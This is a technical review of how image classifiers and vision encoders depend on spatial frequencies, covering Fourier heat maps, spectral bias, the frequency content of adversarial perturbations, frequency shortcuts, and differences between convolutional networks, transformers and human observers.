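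Encoders also differ in how much frequency information they keep. *Beyond Compression* (2026) measures how well a linear readout can recover the strength of each frequency band from an encoder's output. CLIP's final step loses almost nothing beyond what compression alone would lose. DINOv2's final summary loses content in every band, but more at low-to-middle frequencies than at high ones. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) finds that the frequency profile across an encoder's layers barely changes between six benchmarks but differs markedly between CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained on labels.

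Wolff and colleagues tested whether fine detail makes a current model's errors less human by blurring the test images for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, without retraining it. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if a model and a person share no more errors than chance predicts, and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same images. Error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with a Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels, then fell with stronger blur, while shape bias kept rising.

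Fine detail therefore accounts for part of the difference between this model's answers and people's, but this does not mean the detail is misleading. The people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and a model can reach the highest error consistency only if its accuracy roughly matches theirs, so blur may raise consistency partly by making a model worse at images that people find hard.

### Adding one grating at a time

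Filters show what happens when frequencies disappear. To find out which added frequencies disturb a network, Yin and colleagues add a single grating to each test image:

new image = X + r · v · U

Here X is the original image, and U is a grating scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1. The number v sets the size of the perturbation, and r is +1 or −1 at random. A Fourier heat map plots the error rate for every frequency and orientation on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

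With v set to 4 for CIFAR-10, the grating raises and lowers pixel values in a 32×32 image by up to about 0.18, nearly six times the common adversarial limit of 8/255. The stripes are easy to see, so a heat map measures sensitivity to visible patterns of a known frequency.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest ones. Training on images with random noise had a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues added noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either of the other two networks.

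They found a similar trade with simulated weather and camera faults. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged over five levels of severity.

| Change to the image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

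Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies, whereas noise and blur change more of the high ones. Adversarial training does the clearest harm on foggy images, where accuracy falls by 17 points, almost twice the drop on unaltered images. Accuracy falls less on images with reduced contrast than on unaltered ones.

Gilmer and Hendrycks gave a drop from 85.7 to 55.3 percent for fog, but according to Ford and colleagues' results, those figures are for the most severe reduction in contrast. Under the most severe fog, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 76.6 to 44.2 percent, so the argument about fog still holds. It is less certain how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on reduced contrast. Averaged over all severities, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network scored 92.2 percent, ten points more than Yin and colleagues' did, while both teams report 77.0 percent after adversarial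 training.

Frequency explains only part of these results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency gratings, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. Fog has a structure that random noise lacks, even if both change the same frequencies by the same amount. The trade-off is also avoidable. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of altered images, raised accuracy on fog to 94.6 percent and improved it on nearly every other change.

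*FastDINOv2* (2025) uses heat maps to compare DINOv2 with a variant trained first on low-frequency images. The variant made far fewer errors than the original when the added gratings had low-to-middle frequencies, but more errors in a band between the middle and high frequencies.

### Which frequencies networks learn first

"Frequency" can mean two things when researchers say, as they often do, that networks learn low frequencies first. Spatial frequency is a property of an image, while function frequency measures how rapidly a network's output rises and falls as its input changes gradually. A network whose answer flips back and forth as a picture slowly brightens has a high function frequency, even though overall brightness is the lowest spatial frequency. Function frequency can also be low when spatial frequency is high, as in a network whose output rises steadily with the contrast of the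 finest possible stripes.

To study function frequency, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones. The input was a single number, so these results don't directly show how networks handle fine detail in pictures.

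In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) connected the two meanings of frequency by altering the training labels of CIFAR-10. They made each label's certainty rise and fall in a wave as the amount of a chosen grating in the image increased. Networks learned the wave more readily when the grating had a low spatial frequency. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the larger variation of natural images at low frequencies and the design of convolutional networks, but their experiment can't separate them.

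Wang and colleagues tested a network on low-pass versions of its own training images as it learned. After one pass through the data, it correctly labelled about 40 percent of the images filtered with a cut-off of 4 cycles. It picked up finer detail later. When they shuffled the labels, so that broad shapes no longer predicted them, the network learned almost nothing that worked at this cut-off and needed 300 passes instead of 100 to fit the data.

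One proposed explanation is that networks learn coarse patterns first because people chose the labels, and people's categories match broad shapes well. A general preference for simple functions could produce the same order. In either case, fine detail could still add accuracy late in training, so the order of learning is a poor guide to how much the finished network relies on fine detail.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

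The belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency led to several defences that blur or compress images before classifying them. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had roughly equal amplitude at all frequencies. These perturbations are high-frequency only relative to natural images, in which low frequencies dominate.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that a perturbation's frequencies depend on how the attacker constructs it, because the sign step in projected gradient descent turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content. Suppose the gradient is a smooth wave with 10 cycles across the image. Its sign is a square wave, which is a sum of smooth waves with 10, 30, 50 and more cycles, and about 19 percent of its power is above 10 cycles. Some of the fine detail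 in a perturbation therefore comes from the sign step and not from the network's weaknesses.

Maiya and colleagues measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affected a network's output on different data sets. For CIFAR-10 networks trained normally, these were mostly high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet networks, they were in the low-to-middle range even without adversarial training. This difference between data sets remained with another architecture and with a different limit on perturbation size. It also remained after the researchers shrank the larger images, so image size alone can't explain it.

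They also trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted 90 percent of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the frequency scale. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by about 2 points for CIFAR-10, 10 for Tiny-ImageNet and 35 for ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10. Much of the early evidence for a high-frequency bias came from CIFAR-10, which now looks like a special case.

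Other work supports the dependence on data but finds that the network also has an effect. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that CIFAR networks are vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, while Tiny-ImageNet networks are vulnerable mainly at low ones. It also reports that a network's own frequency bias affects the perturbations. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) took the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels and found that the frequencies to which networks were most sensitive varied with the data set, training method and architecture.

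In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Abello, Hirata and Wang objected that earlier studies had chosen their cut-offs by intuition. They divided the frequencies of each data set into bands with equal total amplitude, removed one band at a time from the test images, and measured how much accuracy ordinary networks lost. The networks relied disproportionately on the higher bands for the small images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but tended to rely more on the lower bands for larger photographs of animals and faces.

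The pattern changes when the loss of accuracy is divided by the size of the change to the pixels. By that measure, the middle-to-high bands mattered most in all four data sets, which Abello and colleagues suggest calling a "mid-frequency bias". On the larger photographs, the fine bands score highly because removing them barely changes the pixels, although it also reduces accuracy only slightly. This ratio matters more to an attacker with a small ε, while the plain loss of accuracy better indicates what the network uses on ordinary pictures.

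### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Adversarial perturbations can also be low-frequency. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes a low-frequency attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. It changed the top label of a dog photograph from the breed to "close-up" without visibly changing the picture. The attack also worked against defences that clean up the image first, since these mostly leave low frequencies unchanged.

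*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that low-frequency attacks fooled the best ImageNet defences of the time about as easily as they fooled undefended networks. Low-frequency attacks had no advantage over other attacks on undefended networks, which are easy to fool with any kind of perturbation. The defences had apparently protected the networks only against high-frequency perturbations.

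Maiya and colleagues judged low-frequency perturbations of ImageNet pictures to be imperceptible, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to be visible. Maiya and colleagues relied on example pictures and did not test observers, so their evidence shows that such perturbations can be hard to notice but not how often people would miss them.

Wang and colleagues' attempt at a defence also suggests that high frequencies are only part of the problem. The first layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. A kernel whose neighbouring weights are similar responds weakly to high frequencies. Adversarially trained networks tend to have such smooth kernels, so the researchers smoothed an ordinary network's kernels by adding to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours.

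Smoothing the kernels raised accuracy under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.03 only from 0.3 to 8.6 percent, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.6 to 63.1 percent. An adversarially trained network scored 40.3 percent under the same attack and 70.7 percent on unaltered images. Smooth kernels are therefore more a side effect of robustness than a cause of it.

Ford and colleagues give a reason to expect weaknesses wherever a network makes errors under random noise. For a linear classifier, the distance d from an image to the nearest error is

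d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1 percent, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noise pattern of that strength in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 5.54, so the attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as large. The neural networks they tested came close to this relation. The formula doesn't mention spatial frequency, and it would apply in the same way to noise that contains only low frequencies. A network that makes even occasional errors under strong low-frequency noise should therefore have much smaller low-frequency perturbations that fool it.

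### When the question changes the frequencies

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so the frequencies that disturb them can depend on the question. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision with 78 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, compression and changes in brightness. High-frequency corruptions changed the answers least in three of four experiments. This differs from the heat maps of ordinary classifiers, but those maps keep the overall amount of change to the image fixed, while the corruptions vary in how much they change it.

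To explain the result, Bucarelli and colleagues mapped how strongly the words of a question draw on each part of the image, then took the Fourier transform of the map. Only 3 to 5 percent of its power was in the highest band. But that band is coarse by the standards of image filters. The map for one set of photographs has 12 × 16 cells, so it can't contain more than 8 cycles across the image. A model could therefore attend to a broad region and still use the finest detail inside it.

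The effect of wording is easier to interpret because the image and its corruptions stay the same. Questions about small details concentrated the map's power in fewer frequency bands and made the answers less stable. Adding polite filler without changing a question's meaning spread the power over more bands. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the filler also cut the variance of corruption-induced changes by 70 to 81 percent.

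## Frequency shortcuts: how they are found and when they fail

A low-pass or high-pass filter treats every class alike, but a network may use different frequencies for different classes. A zebra's stripes, for example, are unusually strong at certain frequencies. If the other classes are weak there, those frequencies may be enough to identify a zebra. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognize a class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, searched for such sets one class at a time. (Their first author is not the Wang who led the 2019 filtering experiments.)

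### The most distinctive band comes first

The first experiments used artificial 32-pixel images, each a sum of at least eight gratings, with the spectrum divided into four bands from lowest to highest. Of the four image classes, one used a single band, two each used only the other three bands, and one used all four. One of the three-band classes also contained a fixed pattern of diagonal gratings. The data set had four versions, each with a different band for the single-band class.

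In every version, a ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies. It learned the class with the fixed pattern next. A classifier therefore first learns the features that best separate the classes, whether coarse or fine. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* that in real photographs these are usually low frequencies, because they dominate the average image of each class.

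For photographs, the 2023 study compares classes with a measure called ADCS. If Eᵢ(u, v) is the average amplitude of the grating (u, v) in class i, then

ADCS of class i at (u, v) = Σ sign(Eᵢ(u, v) − Eⱼ(u, v)), summed over all the other classes j

With ten classes, the measure ranges from −9, where the class has the lowest amplitude, to 9, where it has the highest. By this measure, hummingbird pictures in ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had less amplitude than most other classes at nearly every frequency, and zebra pictures had more at middle and high frequencies. Networks learned to recognize these two classes sooner than the rest. However, the measure ignores how large the differences are and describes only the images, not the networks.

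### Removing one frequency at a time

To find out which frequencies a trained network uses, Wang and colleagues deleted one frequency from all the test images of a class and recorded how much the loss rose. They repeated this for every frequency and kept the 5 percent whose removal raised the loss most. These frequencies form the class's dominant frequency map, a mask that marks which frequencies to keep.

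They then passed the whole test set through each map and calculated the true-positive rate, which is the share of the class's own images that the network still labels correctly, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of other images that it assigns to the class. If both are high, the few remaining frequencies are enough for the network to predict the class, even when the image shows something else. The table gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate.

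| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80% / 12% | 54% / 19% | 80% / 4% |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26% / 1% | 18% / 6% | 22% / 1% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16% / 1% | 88% / 24% | 34% / 3% |
| ResNet-18 with style transfer | 6% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 98% / 55% |
| ResNet-50 | 16% / 5% | 70% / 23% | 42% / 4% |
| VGG-16 | 6% / 5% | 70% / 42% | 66% / 4% |

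AutoAugment weakened all three shortcuts. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the container ship shortcut. Training on style-transfer images, which is meant to make networks use shape, produced a very strong shortcut for Siamese cats. The larger ResNet-50 did not have the zebra shortcut, but its true-positive rate for airliners was 54 percent, compared with 8 percent for ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues conclude that frequency shortcuts can involve shape as well as texture, and that neither larger networks nor common augmentations reliably prevent them.

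They also built a test set, ImageNet-SCT, to see whether these shortcuts fail under new conditions. It contains 700 pictures in seven styles, including cartoons, sketches and sculptures, and replaces each original class with a related one. For example, horses replace zebras, so "zebra" is the correct answer for a horse. ResNet-18 got 3 percent of the horses right, compared with an average of 37 percent over all classes. The researchers attribute the low score on horses to the model's reliance on stripes.

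This is weak evidence, because the AutoAugment network had a much weaker zebra shortcut but got none of the horses right. Also, a network that had learned well what zebras look like might reasonably classify a plain brown horse as an ox, another of the ten classes.

### Searching for groups of frequencies

Removing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that work together. Suppose either of two gratings is enough to identify a class. Deleting one leaves the other, so the loss barely rises and both rank as unimportant. The method is also slow, because it repeats the test for every frequency in every class.

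Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, test groups of frequencies instead. For 224-pixel images, their hierarchical search works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrum into patches of 56 × 56 entries. These are blocks of neighbouring frequencies, not regions of the picture.
2. Choose 60 percent of the patches at random and filter a sample of training images to keep only those frequencies. Repeat this for 500 random choices.
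3. Measure the network's loss on each class for every choice, and keep the choices with the lowest loss for that class.
4. Divide the spectrum into smaller patches and sample again, this time only from inside one of the sets kept in the previous step. The patches shrink from 56 to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2 entries on a side.
5. After the sixth stage, save the best set for each class as its dominant frequency map.

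Each of the six stages keeps 60 percent of the remaining frequencies, so the final map contains about 5 percent (0.6⁶) of the original ones. With a ResNet-18 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the search took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers estimate that the older method would have needed 8,500 hours, based on its running time for ten classes.

A map that keeps five percent of a 224-pixel image's spectrum still has more than 2,300 of the 50,176 entries. If these were all the lowest frequencies, they would reach about 27 cycles per image, nearly as much detail as a 56-pixel thumbnail can hold. People can recognize many objects in such a thumbnail. The actual maps are more scattered, but the size of the set alone does not make it a shortcut.

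On ImageNet-10, the new search found much stronger shortcuts than the old one for several classes. The true-positive rate rose from 8 to 88 percent for airliners and from 2 to 90 percent for oxen, though it fell from 80 to 70 percent for zebras. Part of the gain arises because the new search chooses the frequencies that give the lowest loss on filtered images, which is close to what the true-positive rate measures. The old search chose the frequencies whose removal harmed performance most.

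### How many ImageNet classes have one?

Wang and colleagues mark a class as subject to a shortcut if the network's true-positive rate for that class, measured with the class's own map, is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the network must recognize more than half of the class's filtered test images. The table gives the number of classes, out of 1,000, that meet the criterion. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and CCT is a transformer that also uses convolutions.

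| Network | Above 0.1 | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Weak shortcuts are common in both convolutional networks and transformers, but very strong ones are rare. The number of classes counted as having a shortcut depends on how much of the spectrum the map keeps. For ResNet-18, 642 classes passed the 0.5 threshold with third-stage maps, which keep about 22 percent of the frequencies. Images filtered with these maps look almost the same as the originals, so most of these classes probably shouldn't be counted as shortcut cases.

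The 2025 criterion also leaves out the false-positive rate. The only class above 0.9 for ResNet-18 was "window screen", which the network recognized in 66 percent of ordinary test images and 94 percent of filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies mainly on the dominant frequencies. But a picture reduced to scattered gratings may look like a mesh whatever it originally showed, so the network might also label filtered images of other classes "window screen".

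In 2023, Wang and colleagues filtered ImageNet-SCT with the style-transfer network's Siamese-cat map. The network then labelled 93 percent of the tabby cats "Siamese cat", which counts as correct, but it also gave that label to 74 percent of the other images. Most of the high true-positive rate therefore comes from the filter, not from anything specific to cats.

### Where texture survives and where it does not

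The 2025 study compared classes above and below each threshold on four more test sets to see when frequency shortcuts help. ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather and other corruptions. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of all 1,000.

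Networks generally did better on shortcut classes than on other classes in the original test set, ImageNet-v2, and ImageNet-C. They did about equally well on both groups in ImageNet-Sketch, and worse on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the shortcuts they found correspond to textures. These textures remain in new photographs and largely remain in corrupted ones, but a cartoon or drawing may omit or replace them.

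The comparison is between different classes, and those with distinctive textures may be easier to classify. That could explain their advantage on photographs, but easier classes should also be easier in paintings and cartoons. The reversal on ImageNet-R is therefore the best evidence that these frequencies cause networks to misclassify images. The results on sketches are harder to interpret because sketches also lack colour.

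A network can have many frequency shortcuts without being fragile. CCT and ResNet-50 both score about 80 percent on ImageNet, but CCT has over four times as many shortcut classes at the 0.5 threshold. CCT still scored slightly higher on ImageNet-v2 (74.8 percent against 74.2) and much higher on ImageNet-C (57.7 percent against 48.9). Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT uses the dominant frequencies without losing the ability to learn other features. Another possibility is that CCT is more robust to damaged images in general. That would raise its score on both corrupted and heavily filtered images, and the higher score on filtered images would be counted as more shortcuts.

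Shortcut classes were also more robust than other classes to a one-step adversarial attack that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. One-step attacks are weak, but the result suggests that many frequency shortcuts are fairly robust features, unlike the fragile patterns in the wrong-label experiments.

### Does the network rely on the frequencies that suffice?

Suppose a network can recognize 90 percent of zebras from their stripes alone and 90 percent from their outlines alone. A search for sufficient frequencies might return the stripes, but removing them would barely lower accuracy because the network could still use the outlines. To show that a network relies on the frequencies in the map, an experiment has to remove them and keep the other 95 percent.

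In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for sufficient sets of pixels instead of frequencies and found them easily. They masked 95 percent of each CIFAR-10 picture and kept the pixels that best preserved a network's answer. One ResNet-18 labelled 94.8 percent of the remaining fragments correctly, compared with 19.2 percent for people. Networks did no better than guessing when the pixels were chosen at random.

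However, a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from different starting weights, correctly classified only 25.8 percent of the fragments chosen using the first network. Two search methods also found different sets of sufficient pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in the data can support the same answer. New networks trained on the fragments reached 95.0 percent accuracy on other fragments, which the researchers take as proof that the pixels contain real signal. But that accuracy could also come from the pixels' positions, which could reveal the label because a network that had seen the whole picture chose them.

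The hierarchical search has a similar problem. Repeated runs on CIFAR-10 found striped patterns for the airplane class, but with different orientations. A map therefore shows one set of frequencies that works, and other sets may work too.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested how much networks rely on different cues by suppressing one kind at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture but preserved edges. It kept only 28 percent when the researchers cut each image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. These results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 claim that frequency shortcuts cause a texture bias in ImageNet networks, since a network that depended mainly on texture should have lost more accuracy from the smoothing.

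The smoothing left about half of the high-frequency energy, though, and a ResNet-50 classified most of the test pictures with high confidence, so the test could have missed some reliance on texture. Even so, a map that yields 90 percent accuracy is evidence that a network can use those frequencies, but only weak evidence that it relies on them when given the whole picture.

### When the coarse frequencies are the shortcut

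In some tasks, the useful signal is in fine detail and the shortcut is in coarse structure. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks that depend on texture, such as recognizing fabrics, types of ground and tissue under a microscope. They grouped the frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, into components from coarse to fine.

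Şirin and colleagues first tested how much networks rely on each frequency component. They trained a network on ordinary pictures, removed one component at a time from the test pictures, and measured the drop in accuracy. In the texture tasks, a few of the coarsest components contributed most. They then removed the coarse components from both training and test pictures. This raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on ordinary test pictures, so the networks had been underusing finer detail that was more predictive. They call this a low-frequency shortcut, using "shortcut" more broadly than usual to include rules that perform badly even in-distribution.

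The effect grew as the pictures shrank. For GTOS, a collection of ground photographs in 40 classes, the lowest-frequency component contributed 28 percent at 224 pixels, 41 percent at 112 and 47 percent at 56. For bowel tissue, the figures were 24, 33 and 35 percent. Coarse frequencies make up a larger share of a smaller picture.

The lowest component is the average brightness of each colour channel. Part of the 28 percent may come from the unfamiliar look of the filtered test pictures. The second test avoids this problem, and the same component matters most there too. A ResNet-50's accuracy on GTOS, averaged over six training set-ups, rose from 69.0 to 76.0 percent when the researchers removed only the lowest component, and peaked at 76.8 percent when they removed four. Most of the gain came from subtracting each picture's average colour.

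The largest improvement, up to 40 percent, was on pictures with simulated fog. But the researchers removed the coarse components after adding the fog, so the filter must have removed much of this low-frequency haze from the test pictures as well as changing what the network learned. A more realistic test used photographs of the same kinds of object against new backgrounds, such as rocks or water. In that test, removing coarse components raised accuracy by 8 percent in one comparison and 4 percent in another.

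### Attempts to remove frequency shortcuts

Removing coarse frequencies does not always help. It raised accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of network and texture task, but not for either vision transformer on the fabric pictures, which show people wearing the clothes. On CIFAR-10, where broad shapes matter more, the gain was only 0.6 points.

Large pretrained encoders also gave mixed results on GTOS. Removing coarse components improved a classifier built on DINOv2 by up to 1.5 percent, and removing the first few made little difference with the much larger DINOv3. Accuracy fell sharply with CLIP. Because the encoders were fixed and could not adapt to the filtered images, this drop shows that CLIP depends on coarse frequencies, but it does not show that those frequencies are misleading.

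Another approach is to stop the dominant frequencies from identifying a class. *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) filters some training images through another class's dominant frequency map. A truck filtered through the frog map keeps the label "truck", so those frequencies are no longer a reliable sign of frogs. With half the training images filtered, a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 77.5 to 81.4 percent, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. AugMix alone reached 83.5 percent, and the two methods together reached 84.6 percent. Training on heavily filtered images could improve resistance to corruption for other reasons, so these scores don't show that the shortcuts disappeared.

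He and colleagues measured the shortcuts themselves. Their method alters the strength of low frequencies in the training images in the way that most raises the network's loss, and deletes frequencies to which the loss is especially sensitive. The table gives averages over the ten ImageNet-10 classes after filtering with dominant frequency maps.

| Training of ResNet-18 | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
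|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| Style augmentation | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Altering low frequencies only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| Deleting sensitive frequencies only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| Both changes | 21.2% | 3.0% |

The claim by He and colleagues that earlier augmentations make networks use more frequency shortcuts holds only for the false-positive rate, since the true-positive rate fell in every row of their results table. Their full method is the only one that lowered both rates. The test set has 50 pictures per class, so the improvement in the true-positive rate amounts to 37 pictures out of 500. An average can also hide a shortcut that moves from one class to another, as happened with AugMix in 2023. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how reliable the measure is, and that the problem of locating frequency shortcuts directly is still unsolved.

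## How architecture, scale and training data change the reliance

Image networks usually differ in several ways at once. Removing coarse frequencies sharply lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP but made little difference to one built on DINOv3. These encoders differ in training images, training objective and size, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. Architecture and input resolution could matter too. The most informative experiments change only one of these factors.

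### Averaging and subtracting

Most networks in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolution slides small grids of weights over its input, and these weights can be negative. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. Its attention layers then replace each token with a weighted average of all the linearly transformed tokens. The weights in this average depend on the image, are never negative and add up to 1.

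The signal +1, −1, +1, −1 alternates as fast as a row of values can. Averaging each value with its neighbour gives 0 everywhere, while subtracting the neighbour gives +2, −2, +2, which doubles the pattern's size. Averaging leaves a constant signal unchanged and subtraction removes it, so averaging is a low-pass filter and subtraction is a high-pass one. A convolution can learn either. One set of attention weights can only average, but an attention layer usually computes several averages in parallel and can subtract one from another.

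Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, looked for this difference in trained networks by taking the Fourier transform of their feature maps. Attention layers almost always weakened high frequencies relative to low ones, except early in the network, where they strengthened them. Convolutions and the transformer's other layers also strengthened high frequencies. Park and Kim then tested a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and a transformer, both trained with the same augmentation, by adding random noise from one frequency band at a time to the input images. High-frequency noise did more harm to the ResNet, and low-frequency noise did more harm to the transformer.

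*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) gives a theoretical argument that stacked attention layers steadily reduce the share of high frequencies. Other parts of the transformer only slow this down, because they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor.

However, a transformer can smooth its tokens heavily and still use very fine detail, because the smoothing removes frequencies across the grid of tokens, not frequencies in the image. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches becomes a grid of 14 × 14 tokens, which can hold at most 7 cycles across. Finer detail is inside the patches, and each token encodes it in its list of numbers. If fine stripes fill the whole image and every patch looks the same, all the tokens have the same content and averaging them changes nothing.

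Filtering the input images tests this reliance more directly. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that convolutional networks depend more on high frequencies than vision transformers do, judging by their ImageNet accuracy on low-pass images. But in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), three newer transformers matched the standard vision transformer on low-pass images and beat it on high-pass ones. All three use attention but add convolution-like operations or process the image at several scales.

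Transformers also have weaknesses at coarser scales. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that adversarial perturbations against them on CIFAR-10 act mostly at low and middle frequencies.

### Training recipe and patch size

Many early comparisons set large, heavily pretrained transformers against smaller convolutional networks, as the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out. When *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) used the same training set-up for both, the transformers were no more robust to adversarial attacks but still did better on out-of-distribution images. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022) likewise attributes most of its transformer's gain in robustness to the training recipe, which includes strong augmentation. With the same recipe, a small transformer still beat a ResNet-50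 of similar size.

Burgert and colleagues found that a basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when they shuffled pieces of the image. They ran the same tests on other networks and on 20 people. The table shows how much of the original accuracy each kept.

| | Pieces shuffled (local shape lost) | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 62% | 87% |
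| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 24% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 61% | 91% |
| ViT (transformer) | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 76% | 95% |
| People | 76% | 98% |

The first two rows use the same architecture with different training recipes. In the first column, the change of recipe accounts for nearly all of the difference between the basic ResNet-50 and the transformer. Some of that gain may come from modern augmentations that resemble the test, such as cutting blocks out of training images. The other rows also differ in size or training data, so they are weaker evidence about architecture.

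Part of the apparent effect of attention on robustness may come from the coarse patches that transformers start with. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) replaced the first stage of several convolutional networks with transformer-style patches and added layers elsewhere to keep computation similar. With 16-pixel patches, scores rose by at least 1.2 percent on every robustness test and by up to 6.6 percent on style-transfer images, but accuracy on ordinary images fell.

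*FlexiViT* (2022) offers a cleaner test of patch size, because the same transformer can run with different patch sizes. Larger patches raised its shape bias, mainly because it recognized fewer textures, not more shapes. For example, a network that gives 20 shape answers and 60 texture answers on a hundred conflicting images has a shape bias of 25 percent. If its texture answers drop to 30 and its shape answers stay at 20, its shape bias rises to 40 percent.

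Burgert and colleagues also object that the "texture" cues in the standard shape-bias test also contain colour and pieces of outline, and cover the background as well as the object. They add that participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

### The band of frequencies used for recognition

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used noise to find the critical band, the range of frequencies that matters for recognizing objects. They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, cut their contrast to 20 percent, and added noise from one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers found the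 noise level that lowered accuracy to 50 percent, then fitted a bell curve to the seven results. The curve's width at half its height gives the width of the critical band.

People's critical band was 1.0 octave wide. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 6.0, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If all three bands were centred on 28 cycles per image, the human band would run from about 20 to 40 cycles and the transformer's from 13 to 62. The ResNet-50's would start at 3.5 cycles and extend past the finest detail a 224-pixel image can hold. Noise therefore impairs networks at many frequencies where it hardly affects people.

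Part of this difference may come from the limits of eyesight. The participants worked online, presumably on their own screens, and noise too fine for them to see can't interfere with recognition. The method measures which noise disturbs recognition, and Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies from the image instead gives different results in people.

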